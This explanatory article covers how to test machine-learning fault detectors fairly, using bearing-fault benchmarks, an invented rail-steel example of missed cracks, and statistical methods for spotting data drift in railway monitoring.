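In *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset*, Hendriks, Dumond and Knox (2022) argued that the usual method of training a network at one load and testing it at another was not a useful test of adaptation, because all the same damaged bearings were in both sets. They instead divided the data by fault size. Each damaged bearing has only one fault size, so this also put different damaged bearings in the training and test sets.

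The comparison covered four neural networks. Two, ACDIN and WDCNN, were designed for vibration signals, and each ran on both raw vibration and frequency spectra. The other two, AlexNet and ResNet, were image classifiers retrained on pictures of the vibration's frequencies over time. Average accuracy ranged from 85% to 95% across the pairs of loads, and from 36% to 53% across the pairs of fault sizes, on a task with seven classes. ResNet was the most accurate under both methods, but its accuracy fell from 95% to 53%.

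Leakage explains only part of this drop. Under the new method, the networks also had to recognise pits of an unfamiliar size, and they trained on one damaged bearing per class instead of three. A smaller variety of examples would lower accuracy even in a fair comparison. However, as Vieira and colleagues note, recordings of the one healthy configuration remained in both sets, which probably made the new scores too high.

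Vieira and colleagues controlled for the number of training bearings by keeping each trained network fixed and changing only the test recordings. They used WDCNN with three kinds of input: raw vibration, its frequency spectrum and its envelope spectrum, which shows how often bursts of vibration repeat. They used the CWRU data and recordings from Paderborn University in Germany and the University of Ottawa in Canada. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random recording with a given fault higher than a random recording without it, averaged over the fault types. Guessing gives 50%. Unlike precision, AUROC does not depend on how common faults are.

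| Dataset | Bearings absent from training | Training bearings, at a new load or level of damage | Later parts of the training recordings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CWRU | 63–64% | 99.8–100% | 100% |
| Paderborn | 54–77% | 87–92% | 99–100% |
| Ottawa | 87–90% | 90–94% | 99.9–100% |

The ranges cover the three kinds of input. On the Paderborn data, the network using raw vibration scored 54% on new bearings, little better than guessing, and 87% on familiar bearings in a new operating condition. A lack of training variety cannot explain the gap, because the network was the same in both tests. The CWRU comparison is less clean because its new bearings again had different fault sizes. The Ottawa gap is small partly because the researchers replaced only some of the test recordings with recordings of familiar bearings.

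The researchers also examined the internal features of one of the CWRU networks for signs of a shortcut. The network was trained on a single load and a single fault size, and it ranked faults perfectly on the same bearings at other loads. On other bearings, its AUROC was 95% for inner-ring faults, 79% for ball faults and 54% for outer-ring faults. The researchers then selected the 15 features weighted most heavily for each fault type. The values of these features were similar in all recordings of the same bearing, but for ring faults they were inconsistent across bearings with the same fault. The network had apparently learned features of particular bearings along with some features of faults. This is direct evidence of a shortcut, although it comes from one network trained on very few bearings.

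Knap and colleagues ran six tests to compare a change of bearing with other kinds of change. They put each whole recording into either the training set or the test set before cutting it into windows.

| What changed | Classes | Best model using engineered features (macro-F1) | Best neural network (macro-F1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CWRU: load and speed | 4 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CWRU: sampling rate | 3 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
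| CWRU: fault size, and so bearing | 3 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Paderborn: operating condition | 4 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Paderborn: artificial to natural damage | 3 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Paderborn: bearing | 4 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Guessing among the four equally common classes in the Paderborn bearing test would score about 0.25, so neither model transferred much. The test set had only four bearings, one per class, and a different four might have given a noticeably different result.

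The poor result for the sampling rate probably has a simpler cause. The models trained on windows of 2,048 readings at 12 kHz, then received windows of 2,048 readings at 48 kHz, with no conversion. Each new window covered a quarter of the time, about 0.04 seconds, so a vibration completed a quarter as many cycles in it. Engineers can avoid this failure by converting the new signal to the old rate, but it could occur in service if an operator replaces a sensor without doing so.

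The best network scored only 0.54 when the Paderborn operating condition changed, even though the same bearings were in both sets. A change of load can therefore be a much harder test on one rig than on another. The CWRU load test was also easy because its speeds differed by less than 4%.

### Models that do transfer

Some models do work well on bearings that were not in their training data. Vieira and colleagues got their best result on the Ottawa data, where a tuned WDCNN using frequency spectra averaged an AUROC of 93% on unseen bearings across 100 different splits of the data. With the threshold set to detect 90% of faults, the model wrongly flagged 7% of recordings without an inner-ring fault, 8% of those without an outer-ring fault and 9% of those without a ball fault, but 46% of those without a fault in the cage, which keeps the balls apart.

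These error rates would still leave many false alerts to check. If 1% of bearings had an inner-ring fault, about 12% of the alerts for that fault would be correct. The figure for equally common cage faults would be about 2%. Even so, the network learned something general about three of the four fault types.

It probably succeeded largely because of how the Ottawa researchers collected their data. They recorded each of 20 bearings when it was healthy, then with slight damage and then with severe damage. Identifying a bearing therefore reveals which type of fault it can have, but not whether it is faulty. In the CWRU and Paderborn data that Vieira and colleagues used, each bearing has only one state, so identifying the bearing reveals both whether it is faulty and which fault it has.

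The number of bearings in the training data also matters. Vieira and colleagues trained models on one, two, three or four Ottawa bearings per fault type, while keeping the total number of training samples about the same. Average scores rose with the number of bearings, and the other datasets showed the same trend. More recordings of the same few bearings would therefore be a poor substitute for recordings of new ones.

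Features based on the mechanics of a fault can also help. Each time a ball rolls over a pit in the outer ring, it causes a small impact. For a simple bearing with a fixed outer ring, the impacts repeat at a frequency of

f = (n/2) × s × (1 − d/D)

where n is the number of balls, s the shaft's speed in revolutions per second, d the diameter of a ball and D the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres. With nine balls, a d/D ratio of 0.2 and a shaft turning at 1,750 rpm, the frequency is about 105 Hz. If the speed changes, an engineer can calculate the new frequency, so a model that looks for vibration at f has a cue that follows the fault from one bearing to another.

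On unseen CWRU bearings, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) that used such features reached an AUROC of 85%, compared with 75% for the best version of WDCNN. The forest also did better on bearings from Hanoi University of Science and Technology, by 81% to 77%, but the network did better on the Ottawa data, by 93% to 86%. Engineered features probably help most when training bearings are few or similar, and a deep network can probably find better features when the data are more varied. Calculating the frequencies also requires the bearing's dimensions and running speed, which an operator may not have for old equipment.

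Other reports of good transfer are harder to assess. The paper that introduced the Paderborn data reported 98.3% accuracy with bearings apparently kept separate, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce such results. More importantly, every score given here comes from training and testing on the same rig. The Ottawa rig also ran at only one load and one speed. The 93% score is therefore good evidence that a model can transfer to a new bearing in a familiar machine, but not that it can transfer to a new machine.

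### Holding out whole machines, sites or materials

A better test reflects the change that the operator expects. If crews will replace bearings, engineers should keep all recordings of some bearings out of training. If the model will be used at a new depot or on a new material, they should hold out all the data from one depot or material. Vieira and colleagues recommend separating the data by machine when the model will run on unseen machines. Where an industrial database identifies only the sensors, they suggest holding out groups of adjacent sensors, because one sensor can pick up vibration from a neighbouring bearing.

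Engineers must keep the machines held out for testing separate from every step that uses data, including choosing the network's settings, setting the alert threshold and calculating any averages for scaling the readings. If they try twenty versions and keep the one that does best on the held-out machines, its score will be too high, and they will need further machines for a fair test. Repeating the whole procedure with different machines held out shows how much the result depends on which machines were chosen. On the Paderborn data, the best network averaged 80% over 100 divisions of the data, but the standard deviation was 13 points and it scored near 50% on some divisions. An operator should therefore look at the worst results as well as the average.

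Using separate bearings for training and testing can introduce another shortcut. To keep the healthy CWRU bearings separate, Vieira and colleagues trained with healthy recordings from one end of the motor and tested with healthy recordings from the other. If the healthy training recordings come from the drive end, every fan-end recording in the training set has a fault, while every healthy recording in the test set comes from the fan end. A model that associates the fan end with faults will do badly for a reason that may not arise in service, so the CWRU scores on separate bearings may be somewhat too low.

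The number of held-out machines limits what the test can establish. In the Ottawa tests, up to 240 test windows came from only eight bearings. Suppose an operator tries a model on n machines, chosen at random from a larger fleet, and it works on all of them. With 95% confidence, the share of the fleet on which it fails is then at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five machines the limit is 45%, and lowering it to 5% takes 59 machines. Thousands of readings from each machine make the result for that machine more precise, but they do not increase n, the number of machines.

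Engineers often retrain on all the data after the test, because training on more machines usually makes a better model. But nobody has tested the retrained model on an unseen machine, and if several sets of cues fit the data equally well, it may rely on different ones from the version that passed. Keeping the tested version avoids this risk but means training on fewer machines. Engineers can compromise by retraining with several random seeds and checking how much the models disagree on any new readings available, though this won't reveal errors caused by a shortcut that all the models share.

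Some shortcuts can raise test scores however the data are split into training and test sets. Vieira and colleagues warn that if every faulty recording in a dataset contains electrical interference that the healthy recordings lack, a model can use the interference to score well even on held-out bearings. The natural way to check for this is to test the model on recordings made by other people with other equipment, but such recordings are scarce. Hurtado and colleagues report that most predictive-maintenance papers use a single benchmark, which is usually not public, and propose that benchmarks include several data distributions. One public dataset, from the storage company Backblaze, covers failures in several hard drive models, so researchers could train on some drive models and test on another. However, the data from different drive models are not fully compatible, which makes the comparison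 harder.

Holding out groups can test only the kinds of variation already in the data. The 59-machine calculation applies to machines from the same fleet, and a new design is not a random draw from that fleet. A railway with images of two rail steels can train on one and test on the other, but this tests only one change of steel. A third steel might crack in a different place or reflect light differently. A railway with images of only one steel cannot run the test until it has installed another and inspectors have found cracks in it.

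## A railway example: cracks in a new rail steel

In this invented example, a railway replaces its rails with a new steel. A model that learned to find cracks in the old steel starts to miss cracks in the new one, while the figures managers normally watch get better. There is no known public report of a machine-learning system failing in exactly this way, but there is good evidence that steel grade affects crack measurements, and at least one railway has judged the severity of cracks by a rule based on a single grade.

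### How steel grade affects crack measurements

Rail grades differ in composition and hardness. British Steel's *Rail profiles and grades* (2026) lists R220, with 0.50–0.60% carbon, and R260, with 0.62–0.80%. Steel with more carbon contains less ferrite, which is almost pure iron, and more pearlite, which consists of alternating layers of iron and a harder iron carbide. For a slowly cooled plain carbon steel, the ferrite share is roughly (0.77 − C) / 0.75, where C is the percentage of carbon. That gives about 29% ferrite in the middle of the R220 range (0.55% carbon) and 8% in the middle of the R260 range (0.71%). Actual rails have less ferrite because they cool faster and contain manganese.

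The two structures respond differently to a magnetic field. Zhou (2014) studied steels with 0.17–0.8% carbon and found that an electromagnetic sensor's readings varied with the ferrite content, because this changed the steel's permeability (how strongly it concentrates a magnetic field). The carbon range covers both rail grades, but the result does not show how much a crack detector's reading would differ between them.

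Railways look for surface cracks with eddy-current sensors, among other methods. A coil sits just above the rail, and alternating current in the coil induces loops of current in the steel. A crack forces those loops to take a longer path, which changes the coil's electrical response. The induced current weakens with depth and falls to about 37% of its surface strength at

δ = 1 / √(π f μ σ)

where f is the frequency, μ the steel's permeability and σ its conductivity. For a typical rail steel with a relative permeability of 40, δ is about 0.09 mm at 200 kHz. If a new steel had a relative permeability of 60 and the same conductivity, δ would be about 0.07 mm, and the coil would give a different reading even on sound rail. A model trained on the old steel could treat that difference as a change in the rail's condition.

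The European standard for eddy-current testing of rails, *EN 16729-2:2020*, lists conductivity and permeability among the influences on the result and requires equipment that can handle different steel grades. Rails of the same grade vary too. Rajamäki, Vippola and Nurmikolu (2016), in *Pyörrevirtatarkastus kiskon kunnon valvonnassa*, a study for the Finnish Transport Agency, warn that residual stresses and the work-hardened surface of a rail produce disturbance signals. Passing wheels create much of that hardened layer, so early readings from a new steel probably combine the effects of its grade and its age.

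Engineers can calibrate a sensor on cracks of known size, but Rajamäki and colleagues say this is reliable only if the reference cracks match the real ones in shape and size. *Design and real-time sensitivity evaluation of directional eddy current probes* describes this problem in sensors developed using artificial rail defects, which responded differently to real damage.

Steel grade can also affect the shape of a crack. Fatigue cracks caused by wheel contact run into the rail at a shallow angle. An eddy-current meter estimates the length L along the crack, and the operator supplies the angle α:

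depth = L × sin α

The usual assumption is 25°, according to *EN 16729-2:2020*, but the angle can vary with steel grade, traffic, tonnage and the support under the rail. By this formula, a meter set to 25° overstates the depth of an 18° crack by 37% and understates the depth of a 28° crack by 10%.

TTCI, a research company owned by the Association of American Railroads, checked one such meter with Norfolk Southern on a coal line in Virginia (TTCI, 2014). Laboratory staff cut up the rail and measured the true depth and angle of four cracks.

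| True depth | True angle | Error with 25° assumed | Error with the true angle |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.8 mm | 21° | 17% too deep | 3% too shallow |
| 1.7 mm | 18° | 24% too deep | 6% too shallow |
| 2.0 mm | 25° | 5% too shallow | 5% too shallow |
| 0.3 mm | 28° | 33% too deep | 60% too deep |

Using the true angle greatly reduced two of the errors. It increased the last one, but that crack was so shallow that the error was still under 0.2 mm. But no non-destructive test reveals the angle, so an operator with a new steel has to assume one or cut up some rails to measure it.

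A larger trial for the US Federal Railroad Administration was less encouraging. Magel (2016), in *Validating Electromagnetic Walking Stick Rail Surface Crack Measuring Systems*, reports tests of eddy-current and magnetic meters with four railroads. The meters could detect cracks and show whether they were growing. None measured depth accurately, and some readings exceeded the true depth by 200% or 300%. Magel suggests that the meters may have measured crack length well but converted it to depth incorrectly, because crack angles vary so much on North American freight lines. The German network operator DB Netz had approved one of these meters in 2011, but that approval did not guarantee accurate depth readings on North American rails.

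These are measuring instruments, not trained classifiers, and neither trial isolated the effect of steel grade. A closer parallel to the invented example is a Network Rail rule for visible cracks. According to *Operational evaluation of inspection demonstrator*, the company assumed that cracks less than 20 mm long at the surface were less than 5 mm deep. Longer cracks could be much deeper and hard to control by grinding. The rule came from studies of R220 rail, and later work indicated that the relationship between length and depth depends on the steel grade, though that needed confirmation. If it does depend on grade, an 18 mm crack might need only grinding in one rail and be too deep for grinding in another, so an inspector could measure its length correctly and still plan the wrong repair.

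### Sleepers, fasteners and surfaces

Other materials affect other sensors. A vibration sensor on a train responds to the rail, the sleepers and the ground beneath them together. In the simplest model, a sleeper of mass m on a support of stiffness k vibrates most strongly at

f = (1/2π) × √(k/m)

A concrete sleeper weighs roughly three times as much as a timber one, so on the same support it would resonate at about 58% of the timber sleeper's frequency. Energy could therefore leave the frequency band that a model associates with healthy track without any change in the track's condition. Real sleepers also differ in stiffness and damping. Phusakulkajorn, Núñez and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in railway infrastructure*, note that track on bridges and curves, and in tunnels and stations, behaves differently from straight track. Comparing timber sleepers on one line with concrete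 sleepers on another would therefore mix the effect of the sleeper with the effect of the site.

Camera-based inspection depends on what a component looks like. *Deep Multi-task Learning for Railway Track Inspection* (2015) describes a fastener detector with separate categories for five clip designs and two more for broken clips. It treats missing fasteners as background. On clear track, the detector found 99.91% of defective fasteners while raising ten false alarms a mile. An earlier method, which learned only the fastener task, found 98.41%. The newer detector also learned to classify materials in the images, and its designers attribute the improvement to this shared training.

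The need for separate categories suggests how such a model could fail on a sixth design. The detector flags an image if it finds no good fasteners, so an unfamiliar clip in perfect condition could receive a low score and cause a false alarm. A crack detector, by contrast, usually flags images or signals that resemble known cracks, so it raises no alert if cracks in a new steel look different or produce a different signal.

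Lighting, camera angle and clutter, such as stones lying on a fastener, also change an image, even when the component is the same. These changes alter the score as a new material might, and the best field measurements of drifting scores come from them.

### The calculation

Suppose the crack model gives each segment of rail a raw score, which can be any number. On the old steel, the scores of healthy segments follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of cracked segments follow N(3, 1). The model raises an alert when a score is above 1.5. This threshold is 1.5 standard deviations from each mean, so recall is Φ(1.5), or 93.3%, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(1.5), or 6.7%.

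The railway then installs a new steel that lowers every score by 1.5, an invented figure that keeps the arithmetic simple. Healthy segments now average −1.5, three standard deviations below the threshold, and cracked segments average 1.5, exactly at the threshold. The last column of the table shows the opposite case, in which the new steel raises every score by 1.5. All three columns assume 10,000 segments, 100 of them cracked.

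| | Old steel | New steel, scores 1.5 lower | New steel, scores 1.5 higher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall | 93.3% | 50% | 99.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.7% | 0.13% | 50% |
| Cracks found | 93 | 50 | 100 |
| Cracks missed | 7 | 50 | 0 |
| False alarms | 661 | 13 | 4,950 |
| Total alerts | 755 | 63 | 5,050 |
| Precision | 12% | 79% | 2% |
| Accuracy | 93.3% | 99.4% | 50.5% |

With lower scores, missed cracks rise from 7 to 50, yet almost every figure on a typical dashboard improves. Alerts fall by 92%, precision rises from 12% to 79%, and accuracy also rises. Even the F1 score, which includes recall, rises from 0.22 to 0.61. Crews who used to find seven healthy rails for every cracked one now find a crack on four visits out of five, and they may well conclude that the model has improved or that the new steel cracks less. Recall is the only figure in the table that reflects the increase in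 missed cracks, and nobody can calculate it without inspecting segments that the model passed.

The AUROC does not reveal the problem either, because it measures only ranking. The gap between the two averages is still 3, so the AUROC stays at about 98% on the new steel. An engineer who tested the model on new rails and looked only at the AUROC would wrongly approve the existing threshold.

The opposite shift is easy to notice because the model flags half the track, or 5,050 segments. Inspecting them all would find nearly every crack but waste a great deal of work. If crews could still make only 755 visits and chose them at random from the alerts, they would find about 15 cracks. If they visited the 755 segments with the highest scores, they would find 93, as before.

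If a missed crack costs as much as 200 wasted visits, as in the earlier cost example, errors on the old steel cost as much as about 2,000 wasted visits. On the new steel, that rises to about 5,000 if the scores are higher and about 10,000 if they are lower. An operator who judged the model by the number of complaints from maintenance crews would therefore worry about higher scores, even though lower scores cost more.

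Gradual replacement would make the change harder to see, as with the points motors described earlier. When a tenth of the segments are new steel, alerts fall only from 755 to 686 and precision rises from 12% to 13%.

### Whether the model knows the steel grade

If the railway does not give the model the steel grade, the example is a concept shift, meaning that the same reading implies a different chance of a fault. At a score s, the odds of a crack are e^(3s − 4.5) / 99 on the old steel and e^(3s) / 99 on the new steel, which is about 90 times as high. A segment that scores 1 raises no alert on either steel, but its chance of being cracked is 0.2% on the old steel and about 17% on the new. The change does not come from cracks becoming more common, since 1% of segments are cracked on either steel.

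If the grade is one of the inputs, the same event is a covariate shift, because the chance of a crack given the score and the grade has not changed, but a previously unused grade has become common. The model still has no training examples of that grade. If each grade has its own yes-or-no input, the input for the new steel was zero in every training example, so the training data provide no information about its weight. If that weight is zero, the model behaves exactly as it would without the grade and misses the same cracks. A numerical input such as carbon content would let the model extrapolate from the grades it learned, but the pattern may not continue to the new steel.

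Recording the grade still helps, because an engineer can then compare alert rates on the old and new rails and send inspectors to a sample of both. Without a record, the engineer sees only that the total number of alerts is falling, which could equally mean that the track is in better condition.

### Tests on railway equipment

Published scores for railway image models are often high. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* lists 99% accuracy for a combination of neural networks on images of railway defects, and about 95% for a newer type of neural network on fasteners. But Bris-Peñalver and colleagues, who reviewed 63 studies of infrastructure maintenance, identify generalisation from one infrastructure network to another as a research gap. The earlier comparison of fault detection covered different seasons, speeds and wagon loads, but not different materials.

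The field study that most resembles the calculation is *Sequential Score Adaptation with Extreme Value Theory for Robust Railway Track Inspection* (Gibert, Patel and Chellappa, 2015). It examined rail fasteners using 813,148 images from 85 miles of Amtrak's Northeast Corridor, of which 1,087 showed a known defect. When good fasteners received poor scores, those nearby tended to as well, because lighting, viewpoint and clutter change slowly along the route. A fixed threshold therefore produced clusters of false alarms. To keep the overall false-alarm rate down, an operator would have to set a stricter threshold everywhere, and the detector would then miss defects on stretches where the images were clear.

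Gibert and colleagues instead set the threshold separately for each image, using a window of 101 neighbouring images. If higher scores mean greater suspicion, the method finds the level u that the most suspicious 5% of the window exceed, then the average amount σ by which they exceed it. Assuming that the share of scores beyond u falls off exponentially, the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is

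t = u + σ × ln(0.05 / 0.001) ≈ u + 3.9σ

Five images are too few for a reliable estimate of σ, so the method also uses the training data and the rest of the route. With clutter present, the detection rate rose from 95.40% to 99.26% at the same false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If those rates applied to all 1,087 defects, the number missed would fall from 50 to 8.

This is strong evidence that scores drift on a working railway and that a fixed threshold can miss real defects. The drift resembles that in the steel example, but it had a different cause, and all the sleepers were concrete. The same adjustment would work on a long stretch of the hypothetical new steel, where the threshold would fall by 1.5 along with the scores, restoring recall to 93.3%. On a short replacement rail, most of the neighbouring scores would come from old steel, so the threshold would hardly move. The method also needs most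 scores to come from healthy components. If the new steel lowered healthy scores by 1.5 but cracked scores by 2.5, the adjusted threshold would keep the false-alarm rate at 6.7%, but recall would be only 69%.

A study of points machines (also called points motors) did test a model on a different type of component. In *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning*, Ci, Di Santi and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 1,110 movements of a single MJ-type machine on a test bench. Their software processed the power signal before classification to remove differences between installations. They then ran the classifier on two sets of machines in passenger service.

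| | MJ machines on a metro | EbiSwitch machines on a rapid rail line |
|---|---:|---:|
| Machines | 28 | 17 |
| Days of data | 121 | 60 |
| Movements | 58,407 | 13,119 |
| Alerts | 178 | 21 |
| Alerts that experts confirmed | 178 | 21 |

The team, from the manufacturer Alstom, chose the MJ classifier for the EbiSwitch machines because the two types have power signals of similar shape. The result is good evidence that a model can find some faults in a type of machine absent from its training data. It also shows that using the classifier on a new type did not cause many false alarms, the second failure in the calculation.

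The first failure remains possible. Experts checked only the alerts, so Ci and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know whether the model missed faults in the EbiSwitch machines. Perfect precision does little to rule this out. If the invented steel lowered scores by 2.5 instead of 1.5, precision would reach 98% but recall would fall to 16%. The model flagged 0.30% of movements on the MJ machines and 0.16% on the EbiSwitch machines, where every alert was for an obstacle and none for friction. The EbiSwitch machines may have been in better condition, or the model may not recognise friction in them.

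For the MJ machines, Ci and colleagues report that the model missed 0.12% of faults, but this was on bench data. They split the bench movements at random, so the same machine was in both the training and the test data. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the size of the test set. A fifth of the bench data contains about 150 faulty movements, so a single miss would be 0.7%. The reported 0.12% may be an average over several splits.

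Mukherjee, Di Santi and colleagues (2025), in another Alstom study, *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance*, classified ten kinds of track-circuit fault, including broken rails, with about 99.3% accuracy. They note that normal signal levels change with location and configuration, so engineers who use simple thresholds have to calibrate them by hand for each segment of track. This is the same difficulty as in the steel example. They present their network as independent of location, but their data come from laboratory experiments and so are further from operating conditions. They also had only one recording for each kind of fault and cut the recordings into thousands of short pulses, which could cause the same leakage as in the bearing tests.

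The same question applies to IBM's image model for the Norwegian railways. In IBM Research's account, a product manager says any railway that does visual inspections can use the trained model, because railways everywhere look for the same basic defects. IBM already offers it to other customers, but the account gives no results from another country. The claim is more plausible for a cracked concrete sleeper than for a missing insulator, one of the model's categories, because an insulator's appearance depends on the fastener's design.

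A direct test of the steel example would need rails of several grades, carrying the same traffic, with cracks of known depth. TTCI had most of this on its test track in Colorado, with ten grades from seven manufacturers in a single curve. Its staff measured cracks in the rails with the eddy-current meter before and after grinding, and the 2014 report shows the readings for one grade. But a lower reading on one grade could mean either that the steel cracks less or that the meter responds less to it. Finding out which requires cutting up rails of each grade, and the railroads and suppliers in Magel's trial agreed that credible calibration would take far more sectioned rails than they had.

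## Detecting unfamiliar data before errors are confirmed

An operator cannot count missed faults until inspectors have examined the assets. The readings arrive immediately, so the operator can compare them with the training data and treat a marked difference as a warning. (Here, a "warning" comes from this comparison, while an "alert" comes from the fault model.) The comparison does not need confirmed labels, but without them it cannot measure recall.

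Banks face a similar delay with models that predict loan defaults, because they may have to wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaulted. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that banks meanwhile check whether their current customers still resemble those in the training data.

### Tests on batches of readings

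The banks' standard measure is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts the readings into bins. If p is the share of reference readings in a bin and q the share of new readings, then

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q/p)

Suppose four bins each held 25% of the readings when engineers built the model, and now hold 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

| p | q | q − p | ln(q/p) | Contribution |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
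| 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| | | | **PSI** | **0.228** |

The first and last bins changed by the same number of percentage points, but the first contributes 60% of the total because the logarithm depends on proportional change.

Whether a PSI of 0.228 calls for action depends on the threshold used. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, quotes a common rule of thumb in which a PSI below 0.10 is a small change, 0.10 to 0.25 is a moderate one, and anything higher is a significant one that requires action. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the threshold for a significant change at 0.2.

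Ba's main objection is that neither rule takes the number of readings into account. Two samples from the same source always differ a little by chance, and small samples differ more. With n reference readings, m new readings and r bins, the quantity

PSI × nm / (n + m)

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom if nothing has changed. For four bins, it exceeds 7.8 only 5% of the time. With 100 readings in each sample, a PSI of 0.228 gives 11.4, which is good evidence of a change. With 50 in each it gives 5.7, which is not. Analysts can also go wrong by using m × PSI, a simpler formula that is correct only if the reference distribution is known exactly. In Ba's simulations with five bins and equal samples, this mistake raised the chance of a false warning from 5% to about 32%.

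Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran several drift tests for 30 simulated days on census data that did not drift. With ten bins and a population stability index (PSI) limit of 0.2, daily batches of 50 people produced a warning on all 30 days, while batches of 200 produced warnings on an average of 1.6 days. Ba's formula explains much of this difference. With ten bins, a large reference sample and no drift, the PSI averages about 9/m, where m is the batch size. That is 0.18 for a batch of 50 and 0.045 for a batch of 200.

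Singh's other results are harder to rely on. Singh claims that a stricter limit, meant to allow for testing many features, greatly reduced false warnings from three statistical tests, but the paper's tables show the same counts with and without it. The experiment is also small and uses only one dataset, so the PSI result is convincing mainly because the theory predicts something similar.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With a million readings in each sample, a PSI of 0.00002 would be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. Du Pisanie and colleagues accept that rules of thumb are hard to justify, but they doubt the value of significance tests on samples this large. They suggest measuring the size of the change directly, for example by the overlap between the two distributions, which is 80% for the four bins above.

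The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not require bins. For every possible value, it compares the shares of old and new readings below that value, then takes the largest gap. In the example, 50% of the old readings and 30% of the new ones are in the first two bins, so the gap is at least 0.20. Between two samples of 100 readings, chance alone produces a gap above 0.19 about 5% of the time.

That test handles one number at a time, and an image has millions. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting a shift in several image datasets. The best method ran each input through an already trained classifier and applied a statistical test to the much shorter output. Engineers can also train a second model to tell old images from new ones, as described earlier for estimating the divergence. If this model picks out the newer image in 60 of 100 pairs not used in training,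 the images have probably changed, because guessing would get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time. This test does not identify how they changed.

### Grouping readings by material

All these tests depend heavily on which readings go into the comparison. In the rail-steel example, the new steel lowers every score by 1.5 standard deviations. If 5% of the readings come from the new steel, the average for the whole network falls by only 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075 standard deviations. To detect a change of d standard deviations in an average, with a 5% chance of a false warning and an 80% chance of catching a real change, a test needs about

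n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / d)²

readings. For d = 0.075 this is about 1,400. If engineers compare the new-steel readings alone with the old-steel average, d is 1.5 and four readings are enough. Four new-steel readings will turn up, on average, among the first 80 from the network.

A PSI with a fixed limit does even worse when computed over the whole network. With bins that each hold a quarter of the old-steel scores, the PSI is about 1.67 for the new steel alone but 0.004 for the network, and collecting more data does not raise the network figure. That figure stays below 0.10 until more than a quarter of the track is new steel, and by then the model is missing half the cracks in that steel.

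Grouping also exposes changes that cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that one customer attribute may raise the average risk while another lowers it, so an analyst who looks only at the average sees a stable population. On a railway, scores might fall on the new steel and rise on a route where the camera lens is dirty.

Testing more groups raises the chance of a false warning. With 20 materials, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false warning is 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the groups, testing each at 0.25%. Here, that raises the number of new-steel readings needed only from four to seven. Ba prefers the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of warnings that are false and reduces sensitivity less.

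Four segments is a minimum, because that figure assumes independent readings and the Amtrak fastener study found that scores from neighbouring images tend to move together. Four segments of one newly laid rail may all score low because of the light that morning, so engineers should choose segments from different sites. They also need to know which steel each rail is made of. If 1% of segments are cracked, all four will probably be healthy. The test would then show that scores on healthy rail have moved, which is a good reason to suspect the model but does not prove that it misses cracks.

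### Monitoring a continuous stream

An operator who runs a test at the 5% significance level every day for 30 days has a 79% chance of at least one false warning, if the results are independent. Sequential methods avoid this by limiting the chance of a false warning across the whole stream of readings.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, goes back to a 1954 paper by Page. It keeps a running total C of the evidence for a change. To watch for a fall of 1.5 in the score x, the rule is

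new C = max(0, old C − x − 0.75)

The 0.75 is half the expected fall, so a score below −0.75 is closer to the new-steel average than to the old one, and it raises the total. Any other score lowers the total or leaves it unchanged, and the total never goes below zero. The table shows invented scores with a warning limit of 4.

| Steel | Score x | −x − 0.75 | Total C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old | 0.3 | −1.05 | 0 |
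| Old | −0.9 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Old | 0.4 | −1.15 | 0 |
| New | −1.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| New | −2.3 | 1.55 | 2.00 |
| New | −0.8 | 0.05 | 2.05 |
| New | −1.9 | 1.15 | 3.20 |
| New | −2.1 | 1.35 | 4.55 (warning) |

Without the floor at zero, thousands of ordinary readings would build up a large negative total, which evidence of a change would first have to cancel. On healthy new steel, the total rises by 0.75 per reading on average, and by a standard approximation the warning comes at about the sixth reading. On old steel, the same approximation gives one false warning in roughly 2,000 readings. If the operator monitors readings from the whole network together, with 5% of them from new steel, the total falls by 0.675 per reading on average, and a warning may take a very long time. CUSUM therefore benefits from grouping as much as the batch tests do.

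The average run length is the average number of readings before a false warning. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that this measure can be misleading. A detector may often raise a false warning early and still have a high average if its other runs are long enough. A finite average also means that a false warning will eventually occur. If each warning stops trains, an operator may prefer to limit the chance of ever having a false warning.

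CUSUM in this form also requires engineers to know how the scores are distributed before the change and to guess how far they will move. Conformal martingales require neither. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) explain them in *WATCH* as a series of bets.

The method gives each reading a strangeness score, such as its distance from the nearest training example. It then calculates a p-value, which is the share of readings so far, including the new one, that are at least as strange as the new one, with ties broken at random. If two of 99 earlier readings are stranger than the new one, p lies between 0.02 and 0.03. If the readings are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

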